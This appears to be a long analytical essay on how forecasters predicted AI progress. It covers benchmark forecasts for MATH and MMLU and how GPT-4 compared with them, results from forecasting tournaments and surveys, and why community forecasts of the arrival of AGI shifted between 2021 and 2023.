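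A single deadline is a poor way to judge forecasts of a score that moves in jumps. The record on MATH did not change for more than a year and then rose by 43 points in a day. A good forecast in 2021 might have given a large chance that the score would stay below 15% and a small but real chance that it would be far higher. The median of such a forecast could have been close to the crowd's 12.7%, but the crowd's forecast left out the chance of a big jump.

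DeepMind's Gopher model passed the MMLU score forecast for June 2022 about six months early. It scored 60.0% in December 2021, little more than two months after the contest closed to new forecasts. In March 2022 another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% with a quarter as many parameters as Gopher.

### The 2021 forecasts for June 2023

A year later, the timing of Minerva's release no longer mattered. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt's review of the next set of results, reports a best eligible MATH score of 69.6% on 30 June 2023, from a system built on GPT-4. In 2021, the crowd had forecast 21% for that date and 52% for 2025.

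GPT-4 held the MMLU record in June 2023 with 86.4%. To match that, the 2021 forecasters would have had to predict a rise of 29 points in the year after June 2022, but they expected a rise of only about 7 points in the first ten months of their forecast. In July 2022, when Hypermind's forecasters already knew about Chinchilla, their median for June 2023 was still 72.5%. The 2021 forecast for June 2023 was therefore very probably too low by well over ten points.

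### Whether the contest was a fair test

Steinhardt, who also gave a talk called *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), considered whether progress had really been surprising or the forecasters had just done a poor job. The prizes were small. The $5,000 for each benchmark came to about $80 per participant for all four years. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022, and that covered the four benchmarks and two questions about computing power. If the money was split evenly, the average participant stood to win about $8 for the 2022 MATH forecast, which was little incentive to spend time reading machine learning papers.

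Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions, so their ranges may have been narrower than they wanted. This could explain the miss on MMLU. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. His MATH forecast had not reached the width limit. He would have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he was about 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

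A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* suspected another problem with Hypermind's interface. It showed the current record beside each question, which may have led people who knew little about the subject to give low forecasts.

The forecasters also had very little data, because MATH was only months old and few teams had tried it. That was a reason to give a wide range, but theirs was narrow. They could also have looked at scores on other new tests. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

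In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* (2022), Lifland similarly writes that he had given too little weight to how quickly AI systems often master new language benchmarks, such as SuperGLUE, where they passed human performance in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. Lifland missed badly on both MATH and MMLU but still finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, so most of his rivals can't have done much better.

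### The Samotsvety forecast

Steinhardt's best evidence that progress was surprising is a separate forecast. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a tool that allowed a distribution of any shape, so neither low pay nor a restrictive interface can explain the group's forecast.

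Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, meaning the group gave only about a one in four chance that the record would be higher than that in 2026. Steinhardt reasoned that the group would have given a much lower chance of such a score by June 2022.

That is a reasonable inference, but Samotsvety did not give a forecast for 2022, so nobody can say how surprised it would have been. A result at the 75th percentile also does not by itself mean that a forecast failed. The two groups also overlapped, since Lifland belonged to Samotsvety and entered the Hypermind contest. Still, forecasters who were well paid, could choose any distribution and were interested in AI also expected slower progress than occurred, so it is hard to blame the miss on Hypermind alone.

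### What researchers expected

Steinhardt argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. His evidence is anecdotal:

- He had thought the crowd's MATH forecast was too optimistic, and he believed that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Some of his students thought the difference was large.
- When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

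Steinhardt acknowledged that no one had collected researchers' forecasts in advance. Planned Obsolescence looked for other advance predictions and found none. In 2023 Steinhardt became less sure of the argument, after AI experts who made formal forecasts in 2022 did fairly well. He had based his earlier impression on hallway conversations, and people may think harder when they have to write down a number. Experts who agree to make forecasts may also be better at it than those who don't.

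### From a test score to a date for AGI

In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Lifland brought forward his median date for transformative AI from about 2060 to about 2050. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He also raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%. Minerva's MATH result was one of several reasons for these changes. It had a more direct effect on his median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which moved from 2047 to 2033.

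Lifland did not think others should conclude too much from two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. An earlier review of Metaculus forecasts had found weak evidence of the opposite error, that forecasters had expected more AI progress than happened. He thought the two benchmarks were more relevant than the average question in that review, but not by enough to outweigh it. He also had no reliable way to turn a surprising test score into a new date for transformative AI, so he adjusted his date by intuition, according to how surprised he was, without a clear idea of which abilities AI still lacked.

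## Benchmark forecasts made in 2022 and GPT-4's results

GPT-4's scores were far above what forecasters had expected in 2021, but within the range that the best forecasters gave in July 2022. By then Google had published Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, and DeepMind had published Chinchilla, which scored 67.5% on MMLU. The 2022 forecasters could start from these scores when predicting the records for 30 June 2023, and they had to look only a year ahead, compared with 21 months for the 2021 forecasters.

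Three sets of forecasts from that summer cover both tests. Steinhardt published his on 17 July, and Hypermind's new round closed on 14 August. The third set came from users of Metaculus, where *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July, four days after Google announced Minerva.

| Median forecast in July 2022 for 30 June 2023 | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
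| Hypermind | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Steinhardt | 82% | 73% |
| Metaculus | About 83% | 74% |
| Result | 86.4% | 69.6% |

The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment under Steinhardt's post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. It is consistent with Steinhardt's remark that the community's forecast was similar to his own.

Steinhardt and Metaculus each missed by about four points on average, too low on MMLU and too high on MATH. Hypermind's forecast was 5.5 points too low on MATH, where the result fell within its range, and nearly 14 points too low on MMLU, where the result fell far outside it. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt, and he had already said publicly that their MMLU figure looked too low.

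### Which version of GPT-4 set the records

The two records came from different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI did not train the model specifically for the MMLU test. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it, and the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* resolved at that score.

The MATH record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and used majority voting, as Google had with Minerva. The public model was much weaker on MATH. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), from Microsoft, reported that an early version of GPT-4 scored 42.5% with one attempt per problem. Minerva had scored 33.6% on the same terms.

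The MATH figure also depends on what the rules allow. In August 2023, six weeks after the deadline, another team reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a score should count. Some thought it odd to forbid a computer program from using a computer. Others pointed out that many competition problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possibilities, and that students who sit these competitions can't use calculators.

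GPT-4 may also have scored higher because it had seen test questions in training. OpenAI's technical report found under 1% of MMLU questions in the training data, far too few to explain a 14-point gap, but the check looked for matching strings of text and could have missed reworded copies. OpenAI also deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of MATH's practice problems, which the forecasting rules allowed as long as the test problems were excluded.

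### How Steinhardt arrived at 82%

Steinhardt made his forecasts in a one-hour meeting with his research group. They listed considerations, looked up figures, wrote down first guesses, then discussed and revised them. For MMLU, he began with improvements that he could already see:

1. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%.
2. Minerva was much better at science and mathematics. On those subjects it scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%, a difference of 20.1 points. They make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model with the strengths of both would gain a third of that, or 6.7 points, and reach 74.2%.
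3. Further gains in science, calculators, better prompting and looking up facts might add about 5 points, for a total of 79.2%.

He then extended the trend in the MMLU record, which had been rising by roughly 1.2 points a month. He guessed that it would continue at three-quarters of that speed, or 10.8 points over a year, taking the record from 74.2% to 85%. He combined the two results and settled on about 83%.

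Finally, he allowed for the chance that no language model would set broad new records in the next year. He counted six that had done so since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^−1.7, or about 18%. This adjustment lowered his median to 82%.

The weakest step is the trend's starting point, which assumes a model that combined Chinchilla and Minerva. Nobody had built one, and Steinhardt gave only a 65% chance that anyone would within the year. If he had added 10.8 points to the published record instead, the trend would have given 78.3%, and his final forecast would probably have been a few points lower and further from the result.

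He was right that most of the gain would come from better general-purpose models. GPT-4 was one, and it was not tuned for MMLU. He had also expected cleverer prompting to help and thought looking up facts might, but GPT-4's score involved neither. OpenAI did not disclose how much mathematical text it trained GPT-4 on, so it is hard to tell whether the extra science gains he predicted contributed to the score.

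### Right for partly different reasons on MATH

For MATH, Steinhardt thought the most promising improvement was a better way to choose among a model's attempts. A smaller version of Minerva found a correct solution somewhere in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but majority voting picked the right answer on only about 43%. Adding up this and other possible gains, he expected a score of about 71%. Extrapolating the trend gave the same figure, assuming progress would slow to 60% of its earlier pace. He raised his forecast to 73% after seeing that Metaculus was at 74%. The result was 69.6%, closer to his original figure.

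The record rose by 19.3 points in the year. Afterward, Steinhardt made a rough guess at where the gain had come from, which adds up to 18:

| Difference between the fine-tuned GPT-4 and Minerva | Points |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 |
| Larger model | +5 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Less specialized mathematical text | −1 |

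For the first item, Lightman's team had GPT-4 solve practice problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those. They did this to make the model write one step per line, not to improve it. But a similar method had raised another model's score on grade-school word problems from 74% to 82%, which is why Steinhardt credited the first item with so much.

He had foreseen most of the other items, but he forgot that developers usually also train larger models on more data, and he did not consider that a new record holder might be worse than the old one in some respect. The improvement he had most hoped for, a better method than voting, appeared in the same paper and added nearly ten points. It didn't count because the model that chose among the answers had been trained on data that the rules excluded. The official record is therefore slightly below what OpenAI's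 researchers could achieve by mid-2023.

### What two good forecasts are worth

The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MATH result was at the 41st. Both were in the middle half of his range, where half of a well-calibrated forecaster's results should fall. A forecaster can achieve this by giving a very wide range, but his was fairly narrow. He gave a 50% chance that the MMLU record would be between 77% and 89%.

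Two results are still weak evidence of calibration. If the results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get both in the middle half of the range 25% of the time. An overconfident forecaster, whose ranges are so narrow that only 30% of results land in the middle half, would do so 9% of the time. Two good results therefore favor the well-calibrated forecaster by less than three to one.

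GPT-4 produced both results, so they weren't independent. On 13 March 2023, the day before its release, the best published MMLU score was 75.2%, around the 21st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and less than three points from Hypermind's median. If the questions had closed that day, Hypermind would have looked like the better forecaster on MMLU.

Metaculus looks less accurate on the larger set of questions that Prieto reviewed. Scores on text and image benchmarks were among the biggest surprises. Prieto did not think these forecasts had been nearly right and then upset by one paper published just before the deadline. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to miss by a wide margin.

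### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the tournament on global risks mentioned earlier, also included questions about MATH and MMLU. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

The aim was to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast the next few years well held particular views about the distant future. Participants worked through four stages. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rewards were meant to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

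The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Several participants gave practical reasons in the comments. One said his team had about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, and that he often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own argument.

The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields. Readers pointed out that 51% of them had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. Good forecasts from this group are weak evidence of what the average machine learning researcher expected.

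Participants predicted the benchmark records for 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH show how easily generalists can miss a result in a technical field. They gave only a 5% chance that the record would pass 55% in 2024, although at the time of their forecasts Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. They had apparently not heard of Minerva, and some may have run out of time. The AI experts did not make this mistake, but their forecasts were due at about the time Google announced Minerva, so they may just have seen the news before forecasting.

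The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts substantially by October. One participant cited the failure of the 2021 contest as a warning against underestimating progress again. The AI experts ended with a median of 80% for 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's forecast had nearly the same median, 80.7%, but a higher 95th percentile, 97.5%.

At least one participant later wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

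### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

In 2023 Steinhardt could judge the tournament only by comparing its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. He expected the AI experts to come out ahead of the superforecasters, and both to look too cautious. The outcomes have since confirmed this. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

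| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Record on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Record on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Record on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All three test scores were higher than either group expected, and the gold medal came sooner. These four errors are more like one large error about language models than four separate ones, as with the milestones that ChatGPT met.

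The experts' MATH forecast looks worse by another measure. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a Metaculus question, closed on 1 January 2025 with a record of 94.8%. That is almost exactly the experts' 95th percentile for 2024, which would mean they had given a score that high only about a 5% chance. The institute's figure of 21.4% makes the experts look better, perhaps because the institute graded the forecasts on an earlier date or pooled individual answers differently. The final Metaculus forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, but the record was already public by then, so that forecast is not evidence of forecasting skill.

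Even the Metaculus forecasters, whose forecasts for 2023 were only slightly too optimistic, were too cautious about later years. In July 2022, their median forecasts for MATH were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025, but the record passed 88% at least six months before June 2025. Extending the trend without any slowdown would have put MATH at 85% in June 2023, which was far too high, and at 100% by the end of that year, so forecasters were right to expect a slowdown at first, though they overestimated its size.

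The superforecasters did poorly on the AI questions but not in the rest of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well.

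Superforecasters and climate experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, but the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among climate experts. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. Some of the AI experts' advantage on the benchmarks may therefore come from a general optimism among experts about their own subject.

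Discussion did not always help the experts. Participants in the tournament also forecast how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030. According to a reader of Planned Obsolescence who looked up the forecasts, the experts started out much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after talking to them, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. Both groups ended between about $100 million and $180 million. The blog's own forecast was for a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

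### Forecasts for 2025

A later survey suggests that some forecasters have caught up, at least on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict five records for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 respondents with the results:

| Benchmark | Record at the end of 2024 | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
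| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate, at 20 points too low. Some respondents had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which might attract unwelcome attention. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high because many respondents expected the record to climb almost to the benchmark's ceiling, as records on other benchmarks had.

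The respondents' forecasts were less accurate for AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct baseline of about $6.4 billion, at the upper end of the growth rates they mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

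These respondents, mentioned earlier, expected HLMI unusually soon, and Epoch AI thinks they probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else. Their results therefore don't show that forecasters in general have stopped underestimating AI progress. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters still underestimated progress by more than anyone else.

Accuracy on the benchmarks also did not show whose longer-term forecasts to trust. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores but were no more accurate. If anything, those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Similarly, in the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on the questions that have closed so far had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

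## How much of the change GPT-4 explains

The release of GPT-4 can account for at most about a quarter of the fall in the full AGI date on Metaculus, and at most about a tenth of the fall in the weak date. These are upper limits because they include every change between the last known figure before the release and the spring of 2023, and some of that change probably came earlier in the winter, before GPT-4 was released.

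GPT-4's share may be larger for AI researchers, but nobody can measure it, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and much else came out in the roughly fourteen months between the two AI Impacts surveys. Researchers answered the first of these in summer 2022, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato had appeared, and still gave a date for HLMI only a year earlier than in the 2016 survey. Metaculus users, by contrast, had moved their date for full AGI about 21 years closer between early April and July 2022. Whatever changed the researchers' forecasts by October 2023 either came after that summer or took longer to affect their forecasts.

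### What each explanation predicts

The Metaculus dates are more useful here, because most of the possible causes should have moved them at different times.

| Explanation | When the dates should fall | What happened on Metaculus then |
|---|---|---|
| Research results of 2022 | March to July 2022 | From early April to July, the weak date fell by nearly 14 years and the full date by about 21 |
| ChatGPT and public access | After 30 November 2022 | The weak date fell by at most a year in the first nine days, then by a little over two more by 24 March |
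| GPT-4 | After 14 March 2023 | The weak date changed little, and the full date fell by one or two years between late March and about April |
| New forecasters | Whenever many people join | Forecasters on the weak question increased by 25% in the month to 12 April 2022, when its date fell six years |
| Copying | Soon after an earlier fall, without further news | The weak date fell by another four years between 12 and 20 April 2022 |
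| A changed reading of the question | When something makes people reconsider the conditions | The weak date fell by three years between 21 April and 19 June 2022, a period that includes Gato |

Four of the six explanations fit the timing of spring 2022, so timing alone is not enough to choose between them. But it is strong evidence against ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the main causes of the change on Metaculus.

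However, people were forecasting with GPT-4 in mind long before OpenAI released it. One commenter under Leong's April 2022 post wondered whether the weak date had moved later in 2021 because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, then moved earlier because people saw PaLM as its equivalent. Hadshar quotes a team in the 2022 persuasion tournament that cited the "rumored upcoming advances of GPT-4" as a reason to think a machine might pass the Turing test within a decade. The upper limits above cover only the effect of the release, not any effect of these earlier expectations.

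### The research results and public access

Leong attributed the April drop to recent papers, and the timing supports him. But Google's Minerva model, announced on 30 June 2022, had no visible effect on the weak AGI date, even though its score of 50.3% on MATH was the result that benchmark forecasters had got most wrong. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, shows that the weak AGI forecast on 3 July was 21 March 2029. That was sixteen days later than the forecast on 22 June.

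Gato had a larger effect, at least on some people. David Johnston, the forecaster who moved from 2034 to 2026, explained his reasons under Jotto999's post. He had doubted that anyone would build one system that could both use language and play games, since the combination might never become an exciting area of research. The question's conditions could then go unmet long after AI was capable of meeting them. Gato removed that doubt, so his eight-year change had much more to do with how the question would resolve than with how fast AI was improving.

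Forecasts on the full question began moving toward earlier dates in about December 2021, if Gwern dated the shift correctly. That was before Chinchilla, PaLM or Gato, which is one problem for the whole research explanation. Gwern could remember nothing pivotal from that month, though dsj suggested that chain-of-thought prompting was starting to attract attention around then.

Public access could also have mattered by convincing people of things that specialists already knew. An anonymous commenter on Leong's March 2023 post argued that news about AGI sounded like the hype for cryptocurrency scams until people could try a model themselves. In the commenter's view, IBM's Watson had not worked, and people could tell GPT-4 apart from it only by using GPT-4 directly.

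Even people who follow AI closely can be surprised by progress they expected. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new ones. He considers this a mistake because he already had the information. If many Metaculus users made the same mistake, their forecast dates for AGI could have moved after ChatGPT even though they learned little from it.

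Reactions to ChatGPT varied, though. In *Updating my AI timelines*, one writer called it a stronger reason to change his forecast than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. Another person in the same discussion made much the same observations and became more worried about AI, but did not change his median date, which was between 2032 and 2042. The Metaculus date for weak AGI moved little in the first nine days after ChatGPT's release, but that may be too short for a fair test, and the further fall by late March could partly be a delayed response to ChatGPT.

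### New forecasters, copying and the wording

Metaculus's formula gives newcomers a lot of influence. If the 70 people who joined the weak question in the month to 12 April 2022 all forecast after the other 284, they would have carried about 87% of the weight, enough to produce most or all of the six-year drop even if nobody else had changed their mind. One commenter under Leong's 2022 post suspected something like this, blaming a surge of attention from excitement about the papers, panic on the forum LessWrong and a boost from Alexander's blog. The commenter could not tell whether the newcomers were being thoughtful or following the crowd.

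The number of forecasters had more than doubled again by the spring of 2023. By then, a forecast entered by April 2022 and never updated had almost no effect on the published date. The published date could therefore have fallen a long way without anyone moving their own forecast earlier. The change in who was forecasting can explain only part of the fall, though, because Johnston and others did revise their forecasts by years. It also doesn't explain why the newcomers expected AGI so soon, for which the research results are an obvious possible reason.

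Forecasters did copy one another to some extent. Johnston said he tended to defer somewhat to the community, and a team in the persuasion tournament argued that deferring to Metaculus might be wise because of its good record. A founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk. People who have studied a question so little have good reason to rely on the existing forecast.

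But something other than copying must have started the change. Copying was also limited outside Metaculus. The tournament's superforecasters could see the Metaculus dates, yet their median date for a similar set of tests was 20 years later. One team wrote that Metaculus users were probably underestimating how hard it would be for one system to master several different tasks.

A new reading of the conditions explains part of Johnston's revision, and perhaps much of the three-year drop in the forecast date for weak AGI that spring. It is less plausible as the cause of the wider shift, because the researchers' date for HLMI also moved thirteen years closer, and their question had no conditions involving an Atari game or a model car.

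### Whether the fall was foreseeable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, mocked Metaculus users in April 2022 for the way they "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". If anyone could see that the forecast date for AGI would keep getting earlier, forecasters should have moved it all the way at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter under Jotto999's post, thought the criticism was fair in the case of DeepMind's Gato model, since DeepMind had only combined components from earlier papers.

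The argument is sound for the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040. A forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next month, on average, should raise it now. Carlsmith points out that this rule is about the average change, and that the direction can still be predictable. If she is 90% sure of something and will learn the answer tomorrow, her probability has a 90% chance of rising by 10 points and a 10% chance of falling by 90, so the average change is zero.

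A median date behaves differently. Suppose that a forecaster in 2023 thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year if it has not arrived already, and that her median is 20 years away. The yearly chance is then about 3.4%. If AGI does not arrive and she learns nothing else, her forecasts will be as follows:

| Year, with no AGI so far | Median date | Chance of AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2043 | 50% |
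| 2024 | 2044 | 48% |
| 2028 | 2048 | 41% |
| 2033 | 2053 | 29% |
| 2038 | 2058 | 16% |

Her median can move predictably later without any mistake on her part. In 2023 she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. There is a 3.4% chance that it will arrive within the next year, which would raise her probability to 100%. If it does not, her probability will fall to 48%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, is still 50%.

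A commenter fitted a trend to the full AGI forecasts from 2022 on, in which the predicted date moved 16 years earlier per calendar year. Without news, the date should have moved one year later, so the news moved it about 17 years earlier. A forecaster who started with a 20-year median and followed that trend would have a median three years away after one year, and her yearly chance of AGI would have risen from 3.4% to 21%. After a second year, her median would be 14 years in the past. A trend like that has to stop almost at once, so nobody could have relied on it to continue.

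A careful forecaster could have changed her forecast as much as Metaculus did, but only if she had previously thought so large a change less likely than not. In early April 2022, the Metaculus date for full AGI was 35 years away, and in late March 2023 it was about ten. If each forecast assumes the same chance of AGI every year, the probability of AGI by 2040 rose from about 30% to about 69%, or 2.3 times. Carlsmith argues that a forecaster should give at most a one in *x* chance that her probability will grow *x* times. In April 2022, a consistent forecaster could therefore have given a rise this large at most a 43% chance.

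The history before 2022 also weakens Yudkowsky's charge. Between November 2020 and October 2021, the weak AGI date moved 15 years later, though with no news it would have moved by only about one year. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted an even later date, but the date then moved earlier. One participant in the discussion under Jotto999's post gave an 80% chance that the full AGI date would become five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would also become five years later. Both soon happened. He argued that the date was volatile and that predicting a large move in one direction deserved little credit.

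Forecasters can change their forecasts too much as well as too slowly. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) studied over 3,000 people who made forecasts about nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their probabilities moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. The same test doesn't work on a series of expected values, such as expected dates, unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain she is, because Augenblick and Rabin proved that any series without that information could come from a perfectly rational person. Median dates pose much the same problem.

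*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) describes earlier research on economic forecasts in which the average forecast reacted too little to news, while individual forecasters often overreacted. The Metaculus date combines many people's forecasts, so it could also react too little. *Shortening Timelines* describes how its writer's median forecast moved from the 2040s to the 2030s. He noted that all his changes had gone in one direction and took this as a sign of possible bias.

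Forecasts can move steadily in one direction by chance. If a forecaster revises a date four times, and each revision is equally likely to make it earlier or later, all four will go in the same direction one time in eight. People then talk about the forecasts that moved steadily and forget the rest.

Farmer and colleagues offer a stronger defense, based on interest rate forecasts. Professional forecasters of American interest rates made errors in the same direction for years at a time. The economists simulated forecasters who learned from each new figure exactly as probability theory requires, but who initially believed that changes in interest rates would fade sooner than they did. These simulated forecasters made the same runs of errors, and their beliefs were still far from the truth after 70 years of data. When their starting beliefs were correct, the pattern disappeared.

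Forecasters of AI may have been in a similar position. Someone who thought in 2020 that making language models larger would soon stop improving them would have found each new model better than she expected, even if she revised her beliefs correctly each time. Her forecast dates would still have been too late. Three years of Metaculus data aren't enough to distinguish forecasters who learned slowly from those who learned properly after a bad start.

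### Whether GPT-4's scores were news

GPT-4's test scores gave forecasters who had predicted them well little reason to change their estimates of when AGI would arrive. The best forecasts from July 2022 were only slightly too low on MMLU and slightly too high on MATH. Taken alone, the MATH result was a reason to expect AGI a little later.

Even so, an expected result can move a forecast date surprisingly far, because it removes the chance that it won't happen. Steinhardt had given about an 18% chance that no language model would set broad new records within the year. Suppose a forecaster who agrees with him gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 if such a model appears and a 20% chance if none does. Her overall probability is about 36%, and it rises to 40% when GPT-4 comes out. If her probability increases by 1.3 percentage points a year, as in the first section's example, this small rise brings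 her median almost three years closer.

Most people also started with worse forecasts. Anyone who had shared Hypermind's much lower forecast for MMLU had good reason to reconsider how fast AI was improving. The benchmark forecasts also left out some of what people learned in March 2023, such as GPT-4's exam results and its ability to interpret images.

GPT-4 also looked close to meeting some definitions of AGI. In his online notes, the researcher Andy Matuschak called it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". He was fairly confident that a specially tuned version could already meet the first three conditions of the weak question, and thought it might also manage the Atari game if it ran fast enough. For someone with that view, GPT-4 was direct evidence about when the question's conditions would be met.

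The scores alone therefore justified moving a forecast by perhaps a few years if the forecaster had predicted them well, and by more if not. Either shift would be much smaller than the 24 years by which the full AGI date moved.

### Groups that answered before GPT-4

Samotsvety forecast AGI twice in the months before GPT-4, with mostly the same people. In September 2022, eleven members gave a combined 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Samotsvety (2023) reports the answers of eight members who met on 21 January 2023, about seven weeks after ChatGPT came out and seven weeks before GPT-4. On average, they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, and their median dates averaged 2041. These figures imply a chance of about 52% by late 2042, when the 20-year period in the September forecast ends.

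On the face of it, a careful group had become much more optimistic in four months, with no GPT-4 to explain it. Samotsvety gave three reasons:

- The forecasters had spent more time on the subject, including on the worry that they mostly heard arguments from one side.
- They relied less on general rules about how often long-awaited technologies arrive, and more on how AI might progress year by year and what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan.
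- They had spent a lot of time using the latest models, had seen other people build new applications on them, and knew that Microsoft was discussing a new investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI.

Only the third reason clearly involves new events, and ChatGPT was probably part of it. The first two could have changed the forecast even if AI had not advanced.

But the definition had changed too. In September, AGI meant AI that would transform the world as much as cheap AI that could replace all human labor would. In January, it meant AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who had better general knowledge than 95% of the population and could consult experts. Samotsvety asked its members to follow the spirit of the definition, which may have narrowed the difference.

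The persuasion tournament suggests how much a change of definition can affect forecasts. Its superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for a system that passes a Turing test and three other tests. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organizers sent participants a follow-up survey that defined AGI almost exactly as Samotsvety had in September. The superforecasters who answered gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. More of them answered the follow-up than the original question, but the different wording more likely explains such a large gap. The change of definition could therefore account for all of Samotsvety's apparent shift.

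The groups also disagreed far more with one another than any of them is likely to have changed in a few months:

| Group and date | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | The same | 3% | 46% | 85% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | An AI passes the adversarial Turing test | 31% | 63% | 81% |

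The three groups' forecasts for 2100 nearly agree, and they differ mainly over the next few decades. Samotsvety's earlier dates are not clearly better, because its members had chosen to spend time on AI and most of their good record comes from questions that closed within a year. Epoch AI nevertheless rated Samotsvety's January update, which it had requested, the best of the judgment-based forecasts in its review.

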